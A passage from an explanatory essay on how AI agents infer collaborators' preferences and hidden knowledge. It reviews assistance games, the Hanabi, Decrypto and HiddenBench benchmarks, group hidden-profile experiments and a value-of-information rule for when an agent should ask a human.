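Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person does better by choosing actions that show a robot what she prefers. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she likes staples very slightly more. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer from two staples that she much prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each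 therefore earns her 0.02 less on her own turn but 4.1 more on the robot's.

In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot can infer from this choice that she has no strong preference, but only because she would have chosen differently if she had one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done in other circumstances. A robot that misjudges whether she is teaching will misread her choice. If it thinks she is just making what she likes best, it will conclude from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5.

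Simulations of a navigation task gave a similar result. With 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to inform it than from those that earned the most reward. An efficient demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is, whereas an instructive demonstrator also visits the other good spots. The robot did best when it assumed the human was fairly but not perfectly rational. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many different preferences predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

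Bridget fits the definition imperfectly. In the basic game, both players see the state of the world, and the human's only private information is what she wants. Bridget's private information includes the payroll run, which is part of the world. A modeller could include it in θ by assuming that Bridget places a very low value on a Friday migration, but the agent would need to have considered that possibility from the start. Also, Bridget has a reason to teach the agent only if she realises that it is watching her and trying to learn.

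### If people do not choose well

All of this assumes that people choose fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and lapses. Her behaviour is the policy π = p(R).

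Even an observer who knows Bridget's policy π completely, and can predict everything she will do, cannot work out her reward function R. Any R is compatible with π, because a planner could ignore R and always produce π. Bridget may have walked to the far room because she wanted it and chose well, or because she wanted the near room and reliably goes to the wrong one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones like the second. If p and R explain the behaviour, so do −p and −R, which describe a person who has the opposite desires but plans as though she had the original ones. This pair takes hardly any longer to state. Other absurd explanations, such as that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does, are probably simpler than the true one, which has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates.

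They reply that people routinely judge what others want and when those people are being irrational, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or an ordinary mistake, and a machine needs similar assumptions built in. They call these normative assumptions, because no amount of observed behaviour can establish them. A language model has probably picked up many of them from what people write about one another, though they may not fit the person it works with.

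Another reply is to model the specific mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. They also cite an attempt to learn how the person plans, which starts from the softmax rule and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

Such errors also matter in practice, because the softmax rule models mistakes as independent slips, which should cancel out. If Bridget walks past the near room every day from habit, an observer who considers only her preferences will count each day as evidence that she prefers the far one. If he thinks she would walk past with probability 0.9 if she preferred the far room and 0.1 if she preferred the near one, five days multiply the odds that she prefers the far room by 9⁵, or about 59,000, and he becomes almost certain of a preference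 she does not have.

The objection matters less when the agent is trying to find out a fact, such as whether payroll runs on Friday. It can use Bridget's behaviour as a clue about where to look and then check the job scheduler, whereas no record can settle what she ultimately wants. The agent could also ask her, although her answer is behaviour too, and the agent has to assume that she is sincere and understood the question.

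### Moves that carry a message

In the card game Hanabi, players depend on each other's choices to learn about their own cards. Two to five players cooperate to build five stacks, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds their cards facing outwards, so everyone except that player can see them. On their turn, a player can play a card, discard one or use one of a small supply of tokens to give a hint. A hint may state only the colour or the number of a teammate's cards. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card.

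Suppose your partner tells you at the start of a game that one of your cards is red. Only a red 1 can be played at this point, and three of the ten red cards in the standard deck are 1s, so the literal hint gives a probability of 0.3 that your card is playable. But your partner can see the card and chose to use a token on it. If she would give this hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it is not, the probability rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72. Most of what you learn comes from her decision to give the hint, and you can learn it only if you consider what she sees.

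*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models playing Hanabi in teams of five, with no human players. Out of a perfect score of 100, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 30.0, GPT-4.1 28.6 and QwQ-32B 28.3, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.5. Even the best team correctly played only about 7 or 8 of the 25 cards on average. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of December 2026 may do much better.

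For every hint, the player giving it wrote down why they gave it and how the teammate would probably interpret it, and the teammate wrote down what they took it to mean. A language model then scored how well these statements matched. Models were better at interpreting a hint than at predicting how someone else would interpret it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 out of 100 on interpretation and 68 on prediction. Interpretation scores also correlated more strongly with game scores (0.76) than prediction scores did (0.58).

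Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on interpretation. A correlation across 14 models does not establish this, since generally stronger models may be better at both interpreting hints and playing cards. Llama-3.3-70B played badly, scoring only 7.2 in the game, even though it could usually explain what a teammate's hint meant when prompted, an ability called literal theory of mind. Its interpretation score was 82, close to GPT-4.1's 84.

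*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests language models on a version of Decrypto, which adds an eavesdropper, Eve. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code and gives one public hint per digit. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve each try to guess the code. Eve does not know the keywords, but she sees all earlier hints and the codes they stood for. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrongly twice or Eve guesses correctly twice, and win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore has to choose hints that are clear to Bob, who knows the keywords, but obscure to Eve.

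Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games between pairs of people and an eavesdropping model, then replayed them with different models as Bob. The human Bobs made 11 wrong guesses and won 40% of the games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 13 and won 17%, DeepSeek-R1 made 19 and won 7%, and GPT-4o made 17 and won 3%. Most of the models did much worse than the human Bobs, although ten games is a small sample and Alice meant her hints for the human partner, whose guesses she had been watching.

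Two simple programs that choose and decode hints by word association each coordinated very well with a copy of itself but did far worse with people, making the maximum of 20 wrong guesses. One program ranked "oil" fiftieth among the words closest to "fire", while the other did not have it in its first thousand. A hint works only if the receiver makes the connection that the sender expects, so an agent tested only with copies of itself may look much better at communicating than it would with Bridget.

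The models also had trouble with Eve's point of view. When Lupu and colleagues asked models playing Alice what Eve would guess, all but Llama 3.1-70B predicted on nearly every turn that she would guess the correct code. She did so about 52% of the time. These models predicted this even on the first turn, when she could only guess among 24 codes, and even when the prompt stressed that she did not know the keywords. They attributed their own knowledge to her, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with Nathaniel. They also failed to act on their prediction, since an Alice who expects Eve to break the code should choose different hints.

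Newer "reasoning" models did worse on this test than the older Llama. When Lupu and colleagues presented *The Decrypto Benchmark* at the ICML conference in 2026, they compared the models' gaps in theory of mind to those of children under five. The comparison applies to the models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which are both now old.

### Learning a programmer's habits

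An agent that works with the same person for months can draw on many more choices than a card player can. If a programmer asks for a web scraper and has used the same software library for her last five, she probably expects it again. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. After each session, the second agent records what the user was trying to do and which preferences she showed, then updates her overall profile. In later sessions, the coding agent can consult the second agent about what the user probably wants.

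To test this, Zhou and colleagues drew on 453 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They built 15 user profiles, each with 20 past sessions, and combined them with 500 real software problems rewritten as vague requests. GPT-5 played the user according to the profile. When Claude Sonnet 4 did the coding, it solved 59.7% of the problems with the user-modelling agent and 18.1% without it. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 57.4% and 13.5%.)

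Access to the old sessions alone did not produce this gain. With the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, letting the coding agent search the raw records lowered its success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. A single Claude Sonnet 4 agent that did both the coding and the user modelling solved about 27% of a sample of 100 problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent has to turn the records into definite statements about the user, and that a separate agent does this better because it isn't also trying to fix the code.

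The 41.6-point gain probably overstates how well the system infers unstated preferences. Success meant passing the original problem's tests, and knowing a user's favourite library or typing style will seldom fix a bug. The simulated users had the full problem description, which the agent lacked, and some would answer only one question or would refuse if asked too many. The user model may have helped largely by showing the agent how to get the description from each user. The system also raised success from 51.9% to 63.4% on a benchmark with no past sessions, so not all of its benefit comes from remembering people's choices.

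Zhou and colleagues then had 17 professional developers use the system for three weeks on their own work. It made 174 suggestions over 209 sessions. The developers accepted 74% as they were and another 12% after changes. Suggestions were less successful when the developer's request was extremely vague, which is when inferring unstated wishes would be most useful.

The study had no control group, and the researchers did not collect the developers' code, so it cannot show whether the suggestions improved the work. Some suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping edits small, would suit most programmers and require little knowledge of the individual. One developer said the system helped to write out rules that were already in earlier conversations. This is useful, but the developer had already expressed those preferences. Bridget's payroll run would appear in such a profile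 only if she had mentioned it before or had repeatedly kept Friday nights clear.

### Better teamwork or a better impression

A controlled experiment with real people gave a less encouraging result. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people cook burgers with a GPT-4o mini agent in a version of the video game Overcooked. The agent had a theory-of-mind module that regularly reviewed what the person had done, described their habits and intentions in a few sentences, and suggested how the agent should adapt. The analysis covered 68 people, who each played three rounds with the module on and three with it off, without knowing what the difference was. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

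| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the score. Averaged over all 68 people, the two versions were less than one point apart. But with the module on, people agreed more strongly that the agent understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the agent did about two percentage points more of the work.

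Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired the agent with a scripted partner. The agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without, which they took as proof that the module improved performance. But each version played only ten games, and scores typically varied by 25 to 30 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the improvement was real, it disappeared when the partner was a person, perhaps because people adapt to an agent that does not adapt to them.

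The module also had little to infer in the kitchen, because both players could see every ingredient, every order and each other's movements. The person's only private information was what they intended to do next. In ToM-SWE, the simulated user knew what was wrong with the software and the agent did not. Modelling a teammate should help more when the teammate has information that the agent lacks, as Bridget does. But so far the large gain in completed work comes from simulated users. Real people accepted most of the suggestions in one study and felt better understood in the other.

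## Noticing that a teammate may hold an unsuspected fact

In the cases so far, the agent had some clue to the missing fact. Bridget wrote about "the run", or moved her own jobs off Friday night, or gave a vague answer on a subject she knows well. In the original story she does none of this, so the agent has no evidence of the payroll run. It can only expect that colleagues know some relevant things it has not heard of, and then work in a way that prompts them to mention these things.

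Psychologists have studied this problem in groups since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone holds favour a wrong option and the right one appears only when members pool the facts they hold privately. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical example. Five people choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city has ten facts, and a good fact counts as one point and a bad one as minus one. When all the facts are counted, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each person sees only some of the facts, and in every person's set Myloria scores 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. All five therefore start out favouring Myloria, and nothing they have seen suggests that they are wrong.

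### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

Stasser and Titus explained the problem by treating a discussion as a sample of what the members know. If n people hold a fact and each independently mentions it with probability p, the fact comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3, a fact that four people hold comes up with probability 0.76, and a fact that one person holds comes up with probability 0.30, even if nobody is secretive or careless.

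The odds are worse when the right answer depends on several private facts. If four people hold one each and the group needs all of them, the chance that all four come up is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. Doubling p to 0.6 raises that chance only to 13%. Each person would have to mention their fact 84% of the time for the group to have an even chance. Adding people does not make a private fact more likely to come up. In a group of seven, its probability is still 0.30, while a fact that everyone holds comes up with probability 0.92.

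Studies of real groups fit this pattern. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups discussed far more shared than private information and solved hidden profiles much less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

The sampling account treats all facts alike, but as Alsobay and colleagues note, people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is usually the wrong one. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, cite a further cause that involves theory of mind. People assume that others know what they know, so they don't realise when they alone hold a fact. Having everybody list what they know should largely fix the problem if chance sampling is the main cause, but if people misjudge what others know, someone also has to make them realise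 that their colleagues' information differs from theirs.

### Four village leaders

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark for language models based on the hidden profile. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can reach West City by a bridge, East Town by a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the trails, so North Hill looks like the worst choice.

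Each leader also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. The leader who knows where the truck was going has no reason to think this matters until somebody mentions the fire. A leader who mentions only what seems important will therefore probably leave the truck out. Bridget is in the same position if she has not heard that the migration will lock her tables.

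Li and colleagues first gave this task and two others to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes, and to groups of four GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows how many individuals chose correctly.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at solving the tasks when given all the facts, but worse at getting those facts from its teammates. Discussion closed the gap between the first and last columns by about 54% for people and about 31% for GPT-4.1.

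The full benchmark has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three and adapted five from published experiments with people. GPT-4.1 wrote another 200, and the researchers kept the 57 that it usually solved when given all the facts and rarely solved when given only one agent's share. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had every fact. The human figure of 38.5% comes from only three tasks, so it is not comparable with the 30.1%.

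Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, but it scored 31 points higher when it had all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that reasoned better alone were not reliably better in groups, and the GPT-5 versions did not do much better than the older and smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

These models are now old. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 65 tasks with two newer models. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, scored 67.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 71.5%. Both match or beat the best of the original 15, so the average of 30.1% is a poor guide to current models. None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026.

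### Where the discussion breaks down

Li and colleagues varied the discussion in several ways to find out what was going wrong. The results below are for GPT-4.1. The tests used different sets of tasks, so each result is comparable only with its own baseline.

| Change | Tasks | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling agents that their information differs | 3 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| Telling agents to share everything | 3 | 0.233 | 0.467 |
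| Making one of the four agents argue against the others | 3 | 0.233 | 0.492 |
| Adding an agent that summarises each round | 18 | 0.037 | 0.241 |
| Two-stage exchange protocol | 18 | 0.037 | 0.800 |
| Forced disclosure | 18 | 0.037 | 0.926 |

In the forced-disclosure test, the program added every fact an agent held to its opening message. GPT-4.1 then chose correctly 92.6% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.2%. The models could combine the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting the facts into the conversation. This explains why the summaries did little for GPT-4.1, since a summary cannot include facts nobody has stated. The summaries helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much more, raising its accuracy from 17.3% to 71.3%, perhaps because its agents had disclosed more.

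The exchange protocol did not reveal that the agents' information differed. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy rose from 0.037 to 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and to over 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

The baseline scores in these 18-task tests are strangely low. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.037 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.173, compared with about 0.34 and 0.55 over the whole benchmark. Fifteen of the 18 tasks were chosen at random, and a random sample should seldom be so much harder than the rest. The tests may therefore overstate the gains from the protocol, although a rise from 0.34 to 0.80 would still be large.

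Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.108 after five rounds to 0.233 after fifteen, then fell to 0.133 after twenty. Li and colleagues suggest that extra rounds reinforce a wrong consensus, but the fall is small and could be chance. Larger groups generally gained less from discussion, which added 35 points for groups of three, 25 for groups of four and less than one for groups of seven. The sampling account predicts this pattern when every private fact matters, but there were only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

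Li and colleagues told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which probably made all these results worse. In the evacuation task, each agent has eight facts, one of them private. If it picks two at random for its first message, it will include the private one only a quarter of the time. The instruction to share everything conflicted with the length limit, whereas forced disclosure bypassed it, so the difference between 0.467 and 0.926 may partly reflect how much an agent could fit into a message.

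### Failing to suspect, or agreeing too soon

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to reason about what others might know but have not said. A simpler explanation is that the agents tend to accept the first sensible proposal. If one leader suggests East Town and the other three agree, the transcript looks the same whether those three never suspected that anyone had more to say or suspected it and agreed anyway.

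The test in which agents learned that their information differed should help separate these explanations, because it gave them the suspicion they were thought to lack. Learning this closed only about a quarter of the gap between 0.233 and GPT-4.1's score with all the facts. Either the agents did not know what to do with the suspicion, or something else was also limiting their performance.

Early agreement seems to be part of the problem. Making one GPT-4.1 agent argue against the others roughly doubled the group's accuracy, and groups of GPT-5 Mini never chose correctly on the three tasks unless at least one member dissented. But a single dissenter lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.889 to 0.306, so too much agreement was clearly not the problem for that model.

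The set-up may also have encouraged agents to agree. A sister version of the evacuation task, in which West City is the right answer, describes coordination as critical and offers each leader a bonus if everyone chooses correctly. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) used a more revealing method, in which agents on a hiring panel gave a public answer during the discussion and a private one in a separate call. An agent whose two answers differ is going along with the others without being persuaded. HiddenBench also has agents vote separately after the discussion, but by then they have read a conversation in which everyone appears to agree.

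Ruan and colleagues provide the best evidence that reasoning about others matters. They told agents to privately consider what each of the others might know, lack or believe, and to use this when deciding what to say. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 67.4% to 75.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 71.5% to 79.2%, a gain of about five tasks out of 65 for each model. Both also improved on a second benchmark, in which one agent collects information from others that can each search only one website. However, the instruction also suggested asking targeted questions and sharing evidence that others might lack. Some of the benefit may come from this advice, which an agent could follow without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

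Both explanations are probably right to some extent, in proportions that vary by model. The exchange protocol cannot separate them because it makes agents share facts and challenge the favourite at the same time. It shows, however, that a good procedure can make up for a lack of suspicion, since agents that follow it disclose their facts whether or not they think anyone needs them.

An agent in HiddenBench also has less reason than one in an office to suspect that a teammate knows something it doesn't. All its teammates are models in the same role, and nobody has told it that their briefings differ, whereas the migration agent knows that Bridget has a different job and can open different calendars. But a HiddenBench agent gets a sign that the briefings differ as soon as a teammate mentions a fact that was not in its own. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed such facts and probed for others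 they were missing. One remarked, "Your point about the dam is new to me." Agents running on weaker models agreed on East Town before the private facts came out.

HiddenBench also requires each agent both to volunteer a fact and to find out others, two tasks that the migration story separates. Forced disclosure and the exchange protocol work mainly by making agents share the facts they hold. In the migration story, Bridget holds the fact, and the agent cannot add what she knows to her first message. It has to get her to volunteer something that neither of them has thought to discuss.

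### Narrow questions and open invitations

An agent can question the right person and still miss a fact it did not suspect. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built team problems from real contracts, financial filings, medical papers and software. Each problem had a set of facts that were all necessary and together enough to settle the decision. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were split among teammates than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when teammates had to find the facts in longer documents.

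In those teams, a coordinator chose who would speak and what to ask them. Park and colleagues compared this with having members speak in turn about the whole problem, using 59 finance problems. Speaking in turn was better by 17.8 points when each member held one of the necessary facts, and by 31.4 points when one member held all but one of them. The coordinator knew that member's rough subject but not which facts they had, so its question often covered only part of what they could have told it. When Park and colleagues replaced each question with "It is your turn to contribute", the coordinator's extra disadvantage when one member held most of the facts disappeared.

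A specific question is most useful when the agent already suspects a gap. If the agent asks Bridget which calendar she uses, she will name a calendar. An open invitation lets her mention payroll, though she still has to know which tables the migration will lock. In these experiments every member knew what the team had to decide, which may be why they could give useful answers to such a vague prompt.

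Inviting everyone to speak can also do harm. On 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues included members who held none of the necessary facts but still reported what they found in their documents. The model making the decision was right 21.2% of the time when it read all the messages, and 68.9% of the time when the researchers removed these members' messages. The other messages had not changed, so the extra material must have obscured or contradicted the evidence that mattered. An agent that sends its migration plan to the whole company may get Bridget's warning and then overlook it among forty other replies.

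Training can teach a model to consult every teammate without teaching it to use their answers. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to coordinate a team and rewarded it only for good final decisions. On contract problems like those it had trained on, the share of cases in which it questioned every member rose from 81% to 100%, and its decisions improved. On problems about company mergers, it still questioned everyone, but its score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

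### A facilitator for groups of people

All the teams in those experiments consisted of models. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a language model could help people with a hidden profile. They recruited 414 people online and asked them, in 138 groups of three, to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Each candidate had ten ratings. Every member could see four of them, plus another two that the other members could not see. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, which was A with four, while B and C had three each. But judging only by the six ratings they could see for each candidate, one member would favour A, one B and one C.

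A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had a facilitator that sent messages only to them. The remaining groups had one facilitator that wrote to everybody. Every facilitator was GPT-5, which followed the chat without knowing the ratings or the right answer. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It scored how helpful each kind of message would be, and stayed silent unless one scored above 70 out of 100.

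A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A. The table also shows how many of the six private ratings of A the members disclosed on average. The last column shows how many groups ended with every member having seen enough to make A the best choice, and how many of those groups chose A.

| | Groups that chose A | Private ratings of A disclosed | All members could see that A was best |
|---|---|---|---|
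| No facilitator | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 | 15 groups, of which 9 chose A |
| Private facilitators | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 | 12 groups, of which 10 chose A |
| Shared facilitator | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 | 19 groups, of which 13 chose A |

Both kinds of facilitator raised success significantly and by the same amount, but only the shared one significantly increased the disclosure of private ratings. Getting people to share more can therefore explain only part of the improvement. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, fewer groups with private facilitators reached the point where everyone could see that A was best, yet many more chose A.

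Some of the gain probably came from groups agreeing more. Groups with either kind of facilitator sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Since success required a unanimous vote, and one member's sheet already favoured A, more agreement could produce more correct decisions even if nobody disclosed anything new. Córdova and colleagues also suggest that private facilitators helped people weigh what they heard, for instance by repeating facts that went against their first preference. Groups with private facilitators did repeat shared ratings only about half as often, after allowing for how much they talked.

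The shared facilitator had a further advantage, because its instructions listed which subjects each member had private ratings for, such as funding or teaching, though not the ratings themselves. A private facilitator's instructions listed only its own user's subjects. The shared facilitator was the only one that significantly increased disclosure, and it did not have to notice an unsuspected gap because it had been told which subjects each member had information on. This may not be why disclosure increased, because everyone could also see the shared facilitator's messages, and the difference in disclosure between the two kinds of facilitator was not significant. The participants had also been told that their information might differ, and had to show that they understood this before they could start.

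Alsobay and colleagues had less success with their city task, which they gave to 281 groups of five. Their facilitator, GPT-4o, did not know who held which facts. It wrote to the group every 90 seconds, often naming someone who had said little. Groups with the facilitator brought up about three more of the 30 facts than groups without one. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of those without. But 23% of the groups with the facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

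Some other groups saw one message before they began, saying that people might have different information and should share it. This had a limited effect, like the similar prompt for GPT-4.1. These groups mentioned about one more fact than groups without help, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 21% of them chose correctly.

People in that study often failed to use facts that their group had already mentioned. If the groups had added up the points for those facts, about 60% would have chosen Eldoron, with or without the model's help. Their decisions depended more on what they said about Myloria, which everyone had favoured at the start. GPT-4.1 did not have this problem in the forced-disclosure test. An agent working with people may therefore have to do more than get a fact mentioned. If Bridget mentions payroll after the team has settled on Friday, the team may still not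 give it enough weight.

The two experiments with people differ in too many ways to show why only one improved decisions. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model that chose when to speak and argued against early favourites. They also used smaller groups, told them exactly how to compare the candidates, and did not start everyone with the same wrong preference.

### Agents that model each teammate's beliefs

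Before language models could do this kind of work, Westby and Riedl built agents that kept an explicit record of what each teammate seemed to believe. They used chats from an earlier experiment in which 29 teams of five solved a fictional art theft. Each member had one clue shared by the whole team and one private clue, and together the clues pointed to one of five suspects. Some people could talk to the whole team, and others to only one or two members.

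Each agent followed one person and read the messages that person sent and received. It kept one set of probabilities over the suspects for the person and another for each teammate they could talk to. Researchers had coded the messages by hand as a strong or weak "yes" or "no" about each suspect, and the agent updated its probabilities accordingly. It then combined them:

P(s) ∝ P_self(s) × ∏ P_m(s)^α

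Here s is a suspect, P_self is the belief the agent attributes to its own person, and P_m is the belief it attributes to teammate m. The symbol ∏ means that the agent multiplies the terms for all the teammates. The number α is the weight the agent gives each teammate's belief, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (the same weight as its own person's belief).

Suppose only three suspects remain. Based on the person's clues, their probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while a teammate's messages suggest that she would assign 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With α at 1, the products are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.04, which normalise to about 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11. The agent now favours the second suspect, although it has never seen the clue that made the teammate suspect him.

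People named the culprit correctly 66.2% of the time, and the agents 77.2%. Westby and Riedl chose the agents' settings to get the highest accuracy on these same teams, so the advantage would probably be smaller with new teams. With the settings that best predicted people's answers, the agents were right 72.8% of the time. People did worse when they had more teammates to talk to, apparently because they had trouble keeping up with so many conversations. The agents did best in the most connected positions.

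Westby and Riedl then simulated what would happen if the agents could intervene. Each agent looked for differences between its own person's beliefs and those it attributed to a teammate. It then forwarded the message, from those it had already seen, that should bring the teammate's beliefs closest to its person's. This raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.1%, about three points more than forwarding random messages, which raised it to 79.0%. No real person received any of these messages, so the gains are only simulated.

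Agents of this kind can notice that their person knows something a teammate does not, but the migration agent has to notice the reverse. These agents could only forward messages that somebody had already written and, like CLIPS, they started with a complete list of possibilities, which the migration agent does not have.

One of the human teams came closer to noticing that a teammate might hold an unsuspected fact. A player who had narrowed the day of the theft to Monday or Thursday asked a teammate, "Did you get a no Thursday info?" The teammate had, and the team settled on Monday. The player did not know whether such a clue existed, but could tell that it would decide between the two days and that somebody else might have it.

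The migration agent can reason in a similar way without any hint about payroll. It can consider what would make Friday night a mistake, and one obvious answer is another program writing to the same tables while they are locked. The database lists the accounts that can write to those tables, and one belongs to the payroll system. The agent still does not know when payroll runs, but it now has a reason to talk to Bridget.

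## Asking instead of inferring

Once the agent sees that the payroll system can write to its tables, it can look for more clues or send Bridget a message. It has to decide whether her answer is worth the interruption and the possible delay.

### When a question is worth its cost

The value of information is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if the agent gets an answer before making it. Write x for a possible answer, P(x) for its probability, a for an action, and U(a, x) for how good that action is if x is true. Then:

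VOI = Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ U(a, x) − maxₐ Σₓ P(x) × U(a, x)

In the first term, the agent hears the answer and picks the best action for it. In the second, it has to pick one action for all possible answers. The difference is never negative, because the agent could always ignore the answer. Asking is therefore a bad idea only if its drawbacks outweigh the value of the answer.

For the migration, let p be the probability that there is a conflict on Friday and L the loss it would cause. If the agent gets an answer, it keeps Friday when there is no conflict and otherwise takes a night that Bridget says is safe, so it loses nothing. Without an answer it has no better plan than Friday, since it does not know which other nights are safe, and its expected loss is p × L. This is also the value of the information. If the question costs c, the agent should ask when:

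p × L > c

Suppose a failed payroll run is a loss of 100 and asking Bridget a question is a loss of 10. The agent should then ask if the probability that she knows of a conflict is above 0.1. If she would keep quiet about 60% of the conflicts she knows of, that probability is 0.20 after her silence and the expected loss is 20, so the agent should ask. If she would keep quiet about 20%, the probability is 0.08 and the expected loss is 8, so the agent should go ahead. The decision changes at roughly 26%. The agent should leave conflicts that Bridget has not heard of out of this calculation because, although they add to the total risk, asking her cannot reveal them.

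The rule assumes that the agent knows whom to ask and what to ask, and that the answer will be reliable. If p is 0.20 and each of five colleagues is equally likely to be the one who knows of the conflict, asking one of them prevents an expected loss of only 20/5 = 4, which is less than the question's cost of 10. At the same p, a vague question that reveals the conflict half the time prevents an expected loss of 10, which equals its cost.

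The calculation also assumes that acting on the answer costs nothing. If changing the date costs 60, a warning saves only 40, and the question is worth 0.20 × 40 = 8. If another night is certainly safe and moving to it costs less than asking, the agent should move without asking.

All of this requires an estimate of p. The agent in the original story never considered a conflict, so in effect it set p at zero and would have gone ahead even if it had followed the rule. Whether agents notice that they have something to ask is an empirical question.

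### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this at the data company Scale AI in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* HiL-Bench, which the company released in April 2026, has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks adapted from two existing benchmarks. Annotators removed or obscured information in each task to create three to five "blockers", 1,131 in all. In 42% of the blockers, a necessary fact is missing, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "the Middle East", which could cover different sets of countries. The remaining 22% are contradictory, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that names southern ones.

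The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions through a tool called ask_human. Annotators had to make sure that the agent could not guess the answers or find them elsewhere. As a check, Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the tool and that at least one model usually solved when given every answer.

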